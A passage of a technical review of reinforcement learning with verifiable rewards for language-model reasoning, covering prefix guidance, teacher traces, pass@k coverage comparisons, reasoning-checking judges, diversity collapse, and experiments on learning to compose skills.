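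Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B, already fine-tuned on long reasoning, had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. The strongest alternative they tested was to fine-tune the model on its own successful responses and then apply reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same training reward with about half the compute, including the compute used to find the successful responses. With equal compute, its final accuracy on the original problems was more than 45 percentage points higher. On AIME 2025, single-attempt accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.3%.

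If a model never solves a problem, it has no successful solutions to cut into prefixes, but the prefixes can come from another source. Prefixes written by Qwen3-4B worked about as well for the Llama model as its own did. Even flawed prefixes can be useful. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) uses prefixes from smaller models and reports fewer groups in which every response got the same reward. The trained model learned to recover from most of the mistakes in those prefixes. Such prefixes can help when the model is stuck in one unproductive approach, but there is no reason to expect a weaker model to supply a step that the stronger one lacks.

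#### Transfer without unguided practice

When Setlur and colleagues trained only on prefixed problems, performance on the original problems also improved, an effect they call *back-generalization*. The improvement spread gradually from problems with prefixes about as long as those used in training to problems with shorter prefixes, and finally to problems with none. This took much longer when all the training prefixes were very long, though the researchers could still measure the effect after 800 steps.

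Setlur and colleagues doubt that this comes only from joining a learned ending to a beginning. On one problem, many of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and about 90% of the model's responses to those prefixes used it at first. This share fell steadily during training, while an approach based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of responses, became common. Responses to the problem without a prefix changed in the same way, so the model was not just learning to complete the solution it had been given. Setlur and colleagues think that guided and unguided responses share internal representations, so a change in one carries over to the other.

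A further experiment suggests that the guidance has to be relevant. The model trained on one problem while its prompt also contained a different problem, with its full solution, that needed the same strategy. It then solved the practised problem 63% of the time within four attempts, compared with 18% after ordinary training on that problem alone. It also solved the problem from the prompt 60% of the time, although it had never practised it. When the two problems were unrelated, including the solved one made no difference.

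This account doesn't seem to conflict with POPE's. Qu and colleagues also say that transfer depends on shared representations, and Setlur is an author of both papers. But the two papers differ on how much the model needs to revisit the prefix, and each relies on close study of a few problems.

Setlur and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the length of the solution for ordinary training, but only polynomially for their method. As in the 20-step example, this is because the model learns the endings first. They also prove that adding prefixed problems doesn't change which policy is best on the original problems, assuming the network can represent a policy that reproduces all the correct solutions exactly.

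### Training on the whole solution

Fine-tuning a model on full solutions before reinforcement learning is simpler than giving it part of a solution, but it worked less well when Qu and colleagues tried it with the same human-written solutions. Fine-tuning on the full text gave 2.00% single-attempt accuracy on the hard set, compared with 13.55% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 15.50% for POPE. It also lowered AIME accuracy from the base model's 48.13% to 33.89%. Fine-tuning on the POPE prefix followed by the model's own successful ending gave 5.14% on the hard set and 38.12% on AIME.

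The paper is inconsistent about whether those scores include reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning that started from the gentler version solved hardly any more of the hard problems than reinforcement learning alone.

Qu and colleagues describe two ways that training a model on solutions before reinforcement learning can go wrong. Several passes over a small set of solutions make the model memorise them. It then gives nearly all its probability to a few continuations, so reinforcement learning has little variety to select from. Stopping earlier avoids the memorisation, but the model then doesn't write reliably in either its old style or the style of the solutions. Qu and colleagues also tried LUFFY, which inserts a known solution among the model's rollouts during reinforcement learning, but could not get it to train stably on these problems.

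PrefixRL's comparison supports the same conclusion, even though its solutions came from the model itself. Fine-tuning on them improved single-attempt accuracy at first, but the model's responses quickly became less varied, and pass@64 started to fall after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

Amani and colleagues found the opposite. In their one-billion-parameter base Llama model, fine-tuning on solutions before reinforcement learning raised GSM8K accuracy from 7.9% to 36.7%. The difference is most likely due to what the models could already do. The small Llama model had no established way of working through problems, so the solutions gave it one. Qwen3-4B-Instruct already reasoned at length, checking and correcting itself, and short human solutions leave most of that out. Training it to imitate 256 of them could easily harm these habits more than the new content helped.

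### A few traces from a teacher

A stronger model can write solutions that look more like a reasoning model's own work. Cai and colleagues use a small number of these in a method they call boundary-aware curriculum RL, which repeats three stages:

1. Sample each training problem up to 256 times, with three different random seeds, and sort the problems by how long the first success takes.
2. Choose some problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and some that it doesn't solve within 256. A teacher model writes a full solution, or *trace*, for each, and the model fine-tunes on them.
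3. Run ordinary GRPO on a range of problems that includes the hardest group and, in most cases, enough easier ones to provide successes.

The standard procedure selects 20 problems per round, ten of each kind. In the runs, the number varied from 20 to 43, so each model received between 60 and 103 traces over three rounds, far less teacher text than in ordinary distillation.

Cai and colleagues trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 500 MATH problems. Their method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. Counting each model separately, the base models had failed 538 test problems in every attempt, and the trained models solved 226 of these at least once.

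We can't tell from the experiment how much of this came from the teacher, because the method adds the traces and repeated rounds to ordinary RLVR and also changes the choice of training problems. Cai and colleagues did not test the traces without reinforcement learning, or the rounds without the traces. They also don't name the teacher model, so we don't know how much stronger it was than its students.

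By their counts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began with 113 training problems that it could not solve in 256 attempts, and after three rounds it could solve 77 of them. The teacher had written traces for at most 60 unsolved problems by then, so at least 17 became solvable without a trace of their own. But the model may have learned methods or habits from the traces for other problems and used them on these.

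The gap over ordinary RLVR also varied by model. It was about 22 points for Llama, 16 for Qwen2.5-7B, and between 3 and 7 for the other three. Ordinary RLVR had considerably lowered pass@256 for Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, so much of the average gap comes from avoiding that drop. Fine-tuning on varied traces between rounds might prevent the drop even if the traces contained no new mathematics.

Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME problems in a single attempt and only 12.2% of AIME 2025 within 256 attempts, while random guessing would solve about 23% in 256 attempts. Zhao and colleagues, who studied self-distillation, measured 61.8% for the same model on three competition benchmarks. Many of the base model's attempts may have run out of tokens or given the answer in a form the checker rejected. The teacher's traces all end with the answer in a box,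 so they could have raised the score just by teaching the model to finish properly. Ordinary RLVR can also teach this, and it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 by 14 points, compared with 17 for the full method.

The benchmarks are also small, since one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. Two more runs would answer most of these questions, one with the same traces but no reinforcement learning and one with the same three rounds but no traces. Until someone does both, it is safer to credit the 9.8 points to the teacher and the reinforcement learning together.

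### Choosing between prefixes and full traces

The first step of POPE measures how often the base model finishes correctly when given prefixes of several lengths. This takes little compute and can also help decide whether to use prefix guidance. If a short prefix produces successes, the model already has most of the skills it needs, and prefix guidance can use them with little risk to its existing behavior. The training set should also include the unguided problems, and the instructions should let the model revisit the given steps.

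If the model succeeds only when given a very long prefix of the solution, training with a single fixed prefix length is less promising, because transfer from long prefixes is slow. Mixing several prefix lengths, or shortening the prefix as the model improves, gives the model intermediate stages to practise. AdaBack also had its clearest success in this setting, on a task with many dependent steps.

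Sometimes the model fails even when the prefix stops just short of the answer. Finishing should be easy from there, so this failure is a reason to recheck the verifier and the answer key. If both are correct, the model probably lacks a fact or technique that the remaining steps require. Qu and colleagues suggest that such problems may need training on the solution itself, but they leave open how to do this without the model memorising it.

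Full traces are the better choice there and for a base model that hasn't yet learned to reason step by step. For a model that already reasons well, traces in a style similar to its own are less likely to disrupt it than brief human solutions. The developer should check the model's scores on other benchmarks after fine-tuning and before starting reinforcement learning, since the fall in AIME accuracy would have been visible then.

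With either method, only unguided attempts show whether the model has learned to solve the problem. When POPE tested the two instructions, the one that gave better results with the prefix gave worse results without it.

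## Measuring whether training enlarged the set of solvable problems

A model that scores higher after training may be solving problems it could not solve before, or solving the same problems more often. To tell which, researchers give the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem and compare their pass@k as k grows.

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, and training raises the success rate to 80% on six of them but drops it to zero on the other four. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 48% of the problems on average, and the base model solves 5%. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solves 96% on average, and the trained model solves 60%. The two models are equal at about 18 attempts. Results therefore mostly reflect reliability when attempts are few, and how many problems a model can solve at all when attempts are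 many.

### The comparison that began the debate

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B with publicly released versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. Each model made between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem, at a temperature of 0.6, with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt and no worked examples in the prompt.

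The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. DAPO-32B and Oat-Zero-7B, two models known for strong AIME results, started well ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but also lost the lead as k increased. The same pattern appeared in programming and visual reasoning.

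Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from a collection of olympiad-level mathematics called Omni-MATH, and tested it on 821 others.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
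| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, the first 150 training steps produced most of the improvement in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

Yue and colleagues describe the base models' lead at large k as consistent, but their comparison of six training algorithms gave more mixed results. On the new Omni-MATH problems, three of the six algorithms matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256, and on 500 MATH problems all six did. In those runs, training did not change coverage much.

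### Which problems a model gains and loses

Yue and colleagues listed the problems that each 7B model solved, because an average can stay the same while the set of solved problems changes. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. Both models solved 19 of the same problems, so the trained model gained one and lost four.

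Such small differences could be luck. If a model solves a problem with probability 0.1% per attempt, it has a 64% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. If the same model were given two sets of 1,024 attempts, it would therefore solve the problem in only one of them 46% of the time.

Yue and colleagues also asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They measured *perplexity*, which is

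exp(−average over tokens of log p)

where p is the probability the base model gives to each token. A perplexity of 1 means that it was certain of every token, and higher values mean that the text was less predictable. The base model and the trained model each wrote 16 responses to two AIME problems. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses matched the lower end of the range for its own, so these were texts of a kind the base model tends to write.

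Two problems are far too few to support the paper's claim that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. A solution can also have low perplexity even if it depends on one token that the base model would rarely pick. Suppose a 1,000-token solution has a perplexity of 1.20 under the base model, and we replace one typical token with a token that the model would pick once in 1,000 times. The perplexity rises only to 1.21, but the base model would write this version about 800 times less often.

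### Right answers from wrong reasoning

At large k, a model can also score by luck. On an AIME problem, 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. If the base model guesses more than the trained one, part of its lead at large k could come from lucky guesses.

Yue and colleagues knew of this issue, so they read the correct responses to the hardest problems, which a model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The table shows the number of problems for which they found at least one response with valid reasoning.

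| Problems | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, without guessable problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Visual mathematics | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

These samples are small, and the base model's AIME figure leaves out a seventh problem the researchers found ambiguous. Before reading the AIME solutions, they had removed 12 of the 30 problems because the 7B base model occasionally answered them correctly without any reasoning. The base model still caught up on the remaining 18, which is better evidence than the full set.

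Judging reasoning by hand can also be difficult. Yue and colleagues print one base-model response as an example of correct reasoning about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The response sets up the right equation but makes two arithmetic errors. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel out, so the final answer, 73, is correct. Readers could disagree about whether to accept this solution, because its method is right but its arithmetic is wrong. At large k, one such solution may be enough for the problem to count as solved.

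#### Requiring correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning. It uses the usual pass@k estimator, but c counts only the attempts that pass both checks.

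Wen and colleagues checked the reasoning with another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Given the problem and the solution, it listed any missing steps and any mistakes in calculation, logic or concepts, then gave a yes-or-no verdict. They ran this check three times on each solution and calculated the results in three ways, accepting a solution if it passed at least once, at least twice, or all three times.

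They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, which other researchers had trained from it. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as before. With the reasoning check, DAPO-32B kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to k = 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. In one rejected solution, to a problem about bounding the diagonal of a rhombus inscribed in a hyperbola, the base model treated the rhombus as a square, put the centre in the wrong place, and still reached the correct answer of 480.

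The lead did not appear on every benchmark or for every trained model. On two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the base model could solve most problems with valid reasoning given enough attempts. DAPO-32B showed no gain on Minerva, perhaps because it was trained only on problems with whole-number answers, while many Minerva questions are physics problems with free-form answers. Another model, trained from a distilled 7B model, had no clear advantage at large k on AIME, even with the reasoning check. The evidence for a gain in mathematics therefore comes from one pair of models and 60 AIME problems.

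#### How far to trust the judge

Judging each solution three times reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If the judge has an independent 10% chance of missing a flaw on each check, a flawed solution has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all three. Extra checks don't help with a kind of flaw the judge always misses.

A judge that is too strict also does more harm to the model with fewer successes. Suppose it rejects 40% of valid solutions. A model with three valid solutions among 1,024 attempts would lose all three 6.4% of the time, while a model with hundreds would almost certainly keep at least one. To check for this problem, Wen and colleagues read cases where a model had a few correct answers but the judge rejected all the reasoning. They agreed with the rejections they checked.

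The judge may still be biased against short solutions, because it counts missing steps as errors. Wu and colleagues measured average response lengths on AIME 2024 of 1,247 tokens for Qwen2.5-32B and 6,908 for DAPO-32B. Wen and colleagues mention that their results could also mean that training taught the model to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no mistakes.

They also offer a reason why rewarding only the final answer could improve reasoning. If valid reasoning leads to the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does, GRPO gives valid reasoning a positive advantage on average and invalid reasoning a negative one. This effect stops once every answer in a group is right. In their training run, the model eventually solved many training problems almost every time, but the judge typically accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of those correct answers.

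### Counting gains and losses on a larger scale

In the October 2026 version of *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues sort each problem by whether both models solve it (kept), only the trained model does (gained), only the base model does (lost), or neither does. They made 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 per problem in other subjects, including science, programming and factual questions.

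Two of the trained models come from ProRL, a method for unusually long reinforcement learning. ProRL adds several measures to GRPO to keep the model exploring, including a penalty for drifting from a periodically updated reference model. ProRL's base model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
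| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. If training had left each problem's success probability unchanged, chance would still produce some gains and losses, in about equal numbers. A split as uneven as 48 to 175 would almost never happen by chance, but one as uneven as 16 to 23 would happen about a third of the time, so the Phi-4 result is compatible with no net change.

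The base model may have solved some of the lost problems only by guessing. Of the 163 problems that the first ProRL model lost, 26 were factual questions from a set called SimpleQA. A base model that names the right person once in 2,048 attempts doesn't necessarily know the answer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their verifiers may not check reasoning and that even rare false acceptances matter with this many attempts.

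#### Puzzles from ProRL's own training

ProRL trained partly on Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. Wu and colleagues tested the first ProRL model on several types of puzzle, with these results:

| Puzzle | Attempts | Base model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| | 8 | 46% | 100% |
| | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 1 | 0% | 88% |
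| | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Boxnet (planning) | 1 | 2% | 10% |
| | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Family relationships | 1 | 14% | 84% |
| | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

The base model could already solve every hard colouring puzzle, and training made success almost certain at the first attempt. More attempts might well have closed the coverage gap that Wu and colleagues report on the 20-vertex puzzles, since the base model's score was still climbing quickly, from 41% at 1,024 attempts to 90% at 4,096. Boxnet is a better candidate for a real gain, since the base model improved only from 33% to 35% when its attempts doubled from 8,192 to 16,384. The base model does better than the trained model on the family puzzles with many attempts, but there are few possible words for a relationship, so guessing would eventually solve them all.

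Formatting can create false gains too. The base model often gave correct answers in a form that the Reasoning Gym checkers rejected, such as "k h g a g h k" for a palindrome that should have no spaces. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and wrote rules to repair such answers. ProRL had learned the expected formats during training and needed less help, so without the repairs more puzzles would have looked newly solvable.

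Wu and colleagues' results conflict with those of Wen and colleagues on programming, where lucky guesses are rare. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason 7B beat its base model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, at up to 1,024 attempts. Wu and colleagues, using 2,048 attempts, found the two models almost level on versions 5 and 6, where training gained six problems and lost eight in total. The base model may have caught up between 1,024 and 2,048 attempts, or the two groups' test setups may have differed.

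### Training on solutions from elsewhere

Distillation isn't limited to what the model already writes, as reinforcement learning usually is. Yue and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from its much larger R1 model. Its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k, while reinforcement learning on the same base model produced no lead that held at every k. They conclude that distillation can add reasoning the base model lacked. However, the distilled model and the reinforcement-learning model learned from different problems and different amounts of text, so the comparison shows what a strong teacher can add but doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

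For a closer comparison, Wu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by supervised fine-tuning on solutions and another with DAPO, both using the DeepMath-103K dataset. Each model then made 256 attempts at every test problem.

| Test set | Fine-tuning: gained / lost | DAPO: gained / lost |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 5 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| AMC 2023 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 |
| MATH-500 | 15 / 2 | 6 / 12 |
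| Minerva | 28 / 18 | 12 / 34 |
| OlympiadBench | 49 / 25 | 25 / 61 |

Across these five sets, fine-tuning gained 97 problems and lost 46, while DAPO gained 45 and lost 110. On a sixth, AIME 2024, fine-tuning gained as many problems as it lost, and DAPO gained one more than it lost. DAPO was often better than fine-tuning with few attempts. On Minerva, it scored 40.8% to fine-tuning's 36.0% with one attempt, but 55.2% to fine-tuning's 66.9% with 256.

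Wu and colleagues don't say where the solutions used for fine-tuning came from. If a stronger model generated them, this is another case of distillation, and the extra coverage may come from that model. The experiment still shows that the base model could improve on these problems, so DAPO's losses were not inevitable.

### Why coverage shrinks

A right-or-wrong reward doesn't distinguish between correct solutions. On the pencil problem, a policy that always multiplies 7 by 12 gets the same reward as one that sometimes adds 12 seven times. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that infinitely many policies therefore get the maximum reward, and the reward doesn't favor the varied ones. The policy the model ends up with depends partly on which solutions it happened to sample. Rare solutions tend to disappear, and *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement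 Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) notes that sampling enough rollouts to catch them often takes too much computation.

Losing one of two methods for the pencil problem doesn't affect pass@k on that problem, but it hurts on other problems, where the lost method may have been the only one that worked. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) describes how this can happen through the model's shared weights. If the model solves a problem 0.5% of the time, 96% of its groups of eight contain no success, so GRPO rarely has a correct solution to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the weights. If those updates reduce the success rate from 0.5% to 0.05%, pass@1 barely changes, but pass@256 falls from 72% to 12%.

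Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that most updates go to problems that no longer need them. If a model's true success rate on a problem is one in eight, its pass@256 is already almost 100%, so further training on that problem can't noticeably raise it. The argument is weaker when one success in eight attempts is only the observed result, because the true rate may be much lower. But it applies well to problems the model solves nearly every time, which soon become the majority. When Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 passes, the share of problems with seven or eight successes out of eight rose from 16% to 64%.

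The later passes achieved little on new problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Wu and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained a 1.5B model with DAPO. After 30 steps, the model had gained 13 OlympiadBench problems and lost 22, and after 300 steps it had gained 5 and lost 61.

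These net losses can hide gains. Yuan and colleagues found that, early in training, their model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it later stopped solving a larger number of other problems. They also trained a version only on problems where all eight attempts in the current group failed, using a fixed reward of −1 so that these groups still affected training. On the harder test sets, this raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256.

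#### What might prevent the losses

Stopping early is the simplest remedy. In another experiment by Yuan and colleagues, with a method that gives less weight to successes, stopping after five passes raised final pass@256 on Minerva from 77.9% to 79.4%, still below the base model's 80.9%. It also lowered pass@1 by about three points.

The evidence conflicts on whether a penalty for drifting from the base model helps preserve its coverage. Plyusov and colleagues' penalised GRPO run, described earlier, kept its pass@256 slightly above the base model's. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 fell well below that of ordinary GRPO. The usual penalty is averaged over the current policy's responses, so it doesn't measure the loss of a solution that the policy no longer produces. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes measuring drift on the base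 model's responses instead, so that the policy keeps training on what it could do at the start.

Making the trained model's output more random doesn't recover the lost solutions. When Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it improved slightly but still fell behind the base model at large k. Entropy per token is also a poor guide to how much a model's answers vary. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL had higher token entropy than its base model (0.52 against 0.44), but the entropy of its final answers was about half the base model's (0.66 against 1.30).

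### How many attempts matter in practice

Whether training has enlarged the set of solvable problems depends on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. With eight attempts at each hard colouring puzzle, ProRL solves all of them and its base model solves fewer than half. With 2,048 attempts, the two models perform equally well. Yue and colleagues use large k to find the limits of a model's ability, not as a practical way to get answers.

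For most users, the small-k result matters more than the large-k result. If a model gets a mathematics problem right once in 1,024 attempts, someone still has to pick out the correct answer, and taking the most common answer would almost certainly miss it. Sampling so many attempts also takes a lot of compute. ProRL's base model averages 10,422 tokens per response on mathematics benchmarks, so 2,048 attempts at one problem would take about 21 million tokens.

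Results at large k matter more when a reliable checker can identify a rare correct answer, as in formal proof and some programming. A developer might then pay for hundreds of attempts at a valuable problem, and a trained model with lower coverage would be the worse choice. Coverage also matters for further training, because GRPO rarely has a correct sample to reinforce once a problem's success rate has fallen close to zero.

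No single value of k suits all these purposes, so researchers should publish the whole curve for each model and the point where the two curves cross. Cai and colleagues reported gains at k = 256 from combining reinforcement learning with a few teacher solutions, and they also examine full curves for this reason.

### A fair test

A convincing test has to rule out guessing, formatting and chance. The following procedure would address the weaknesses in the experiments above.

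1. Choose several hundred problems that neither model has trained on, preferably published after the base model's training data ended. Proofs and well-tested programs are better than short numerical answers, because they are much harder to guess. A year's AIME has only 30 problems across its two papers, so a couple of lucky answers can noticeably change the score.

2. Give both models the same prompts, token limit and number of attempts, and accept a correct answer in any clear form. When Yuan and colleagues accepted any boxed answer in a response, not just one in the expected place, the base model's score rose on every benchmark. Try several temperatures for each model. Also run a version that allows every token, since all three groups who studied loss of coverage here limited sampling to the likeliest tokens that make up 95% of the probability. A solution that needs an excluded token is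 then impossible at any k.

3. If the test concerns problems that the base model never solves, select them with one set of attempts and measure both models with a new set. A model with a 0.3% success rate fails 256 attempts in a row 46% of the time, and then has a 54% chance of succeeding in the next 256. Without fresh attempts by the base model, more than half of such problems could look newly solvable after training that did nothing.

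4. Count the problems kept, gained, lost and solved by neither, at several values of k. Run the base model a second time and compare it with itself, to see how many gains and losses chance produces.

5. Read the reasoning whenever a model has only a few successes on a problem, without knowing which model wrote it. A language model can sort the responses first, but people should check a sample of those it accepts as well as those it rejects.

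6. Train a control model that learns only the answer format, and test it in the same way. If the main training used solutions from a teacher, fine-tune another copy on those solutions alone. Repeat the main run with different random seeds and test several checkpoints, since coverage can rise early and fall later.

7. Report each gain as a change in success probability. If the base model fails 8,192 fresh attempts at a problem, its success rate is below 0.037% with 95% confidence. If the trained model then succeeds 5% of the time with valid reasoning, training has made success at least 130 times more likely, whether or not the base model would have found a solution eventually.

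## Where training has reached problems the starting model never solved

Earlier in the report, models went from no successes to many on the Manufactoria puzzles after staged rewards, and on the star graphs after easier graphs were added. Cai and colleagues also reported newly solved problems, but a teacher had written some of the training solutions. The experiments below mostly do without a teacher and control what the model knows beforehand, which makes it easier to see where a new success comes from.

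### Learning to combine known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught 25 string-manipulation functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One removes adjacent duplicate characters, so "aab" becomes "ab". Each function had a meaningless name, such as func_16. The researchers showed the model each definition and kept its correct worked solutions. They then fine-tuned it on those solutions with the definitions removed, and from then on showed it only the names.

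They then divided the functions into two sets. They trained the model on pairs from one set, applying one function and then another to the result, and tested it on combinations from the other set, so it could not pass by remembering particular pairs.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near zero |
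| Filtering and fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Training on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90% but barely improved accuracy on combinations. Training on pairs also improved accuracy on deeper nesting, which rose from 1% to 15% for four functions. Accuracy still fell by about half or more with each added function. If the model had applied each function correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes had been independent, it would have solved 73% of the three-function problems.

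The three-function problems are a poor test of expansion because the starting model already solved about 5% of them. Problems with deeper nesting are a better test. With five functions, the trained model led by 4 points at one attempt and by about 25 points at 1,024 attempts. The gap widened with more attempts, whereas in the comparisons by Yue and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, the base model usually caught up.

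The gap between reinforcement learning and filtering is surprisingly large, given that the two performed almost equally well in Xiong and colleagues' mathematics experiment. Part of the gap may come from the amount of training on new samples. Filtering had six rounds of new samples, while reinforcement learning kept drawing them throughout several hundred steps.

The first stage of training may also have made the starting model look worse than it was. The model had just practised problems with exactly one function, and more than half of its responses to three-function problems ignored the nesting. After it practised two-function problems, none of its responses ignored the nesting, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function. Reinforcement learning might have taught the model to compose functions, or it might have removed a habit, learned in fine-tuning, of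 stopping after one function. Including examples of composition with unrelated functions in the first stage would help to separate these explanations.

Results on a second task, Countdown, make the habit explanation less plausible. In Countdown, the solver combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved 17% of three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on string combinations, with no Countdown problems, raised this to 35%. The same training on single string functions raised it to about 20%, and a model that hadn't learned the Countdown basics failed completely.

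Longer chains may test a model's ability to sustain many steps as much as its ability to compose skills. Park, Kaur and Arora, in *How does RL induce skill composition?*, argue that researchers often confuse the two. They study Countdown by representing each solution as a tree and tracking success separately for each tree shape. Expressions with the same number of operations can combine them differently, so this method separates a solution's structure from its length.

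He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also vary the structure, using operations on lists, trees and other ways of storing data. They trained one copy of a model on single operations and another on sequences of operations, for the same number of training steps. Training on sequences usually helped with single operations too, but training on single operations transferred poorly to sequences. The difference grew when sequences mixed insertions with deletions, and was largest when the model had to work out several branches separately and then merge them. Both copies handled the individual steps of this branching task almost perfectly, but the accuracy of the copy trained on single operations soon fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

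### When combination does not appear

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a case where reinforcement learning did not teach composition. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic modulo 11, with made-up symbols in place of digits. In some problems the model had to compute the result of a series of operations, and in others it had to find the starting number from the result. The researchers then chained three to five of these problems, each using the previous answer, and trained the model on the chains with GRPO.

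Reinforcement learning substantially improved the model's performance on longer chains if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without chains of two in the fine-tuning, it brought no improvement, although the model could solve the separate parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this is in tension with the string experiment.

One difference is that Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, while the arithmetic model went straight to chains of three or more. Another is that the arithmetic model can more easily guess the right answer. With eleven possible answers, a blind guess is right 9% of the time, and a group of eight guesses contains at least one correct answer 53% of the time, so GRPO would often reinforce reasoning that had nothing to do with the answer. Lucky guesses are far rarer when the answer is a transformed string. Reinforcement learning on chains of two, with a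 larger set of numbers, would test both explanations.

In the same paper, one copy of the model learned only to work forwards through the operations, and another learned to work either forwards or backwards. On harder problems, reinforcement learning raised the second copy's accuracy from 47.0% to 95.7%, largely by matching each type of problem to the method that suited it. The forward-only copy never found the backward method, and its accuracy on problems that asked for the starting number stayed at about 11%, close to the rate for guessing.

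### Building shortcuts

The string and arithmetic models had learned from ordinary text before the experiments, so nobody knows exactly what they had seen. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch on an artificial language with known rules. One rule might allow "ae" to become "c", and another "bc" to become "a". The model had to reduce a long word to a single letter within 256 tokens, writing out each step.

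The hardest problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within that limit. The starting model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After GRPO, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had begun to merge steps, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", which combines the two rules above, and to apply independent rules in one step.

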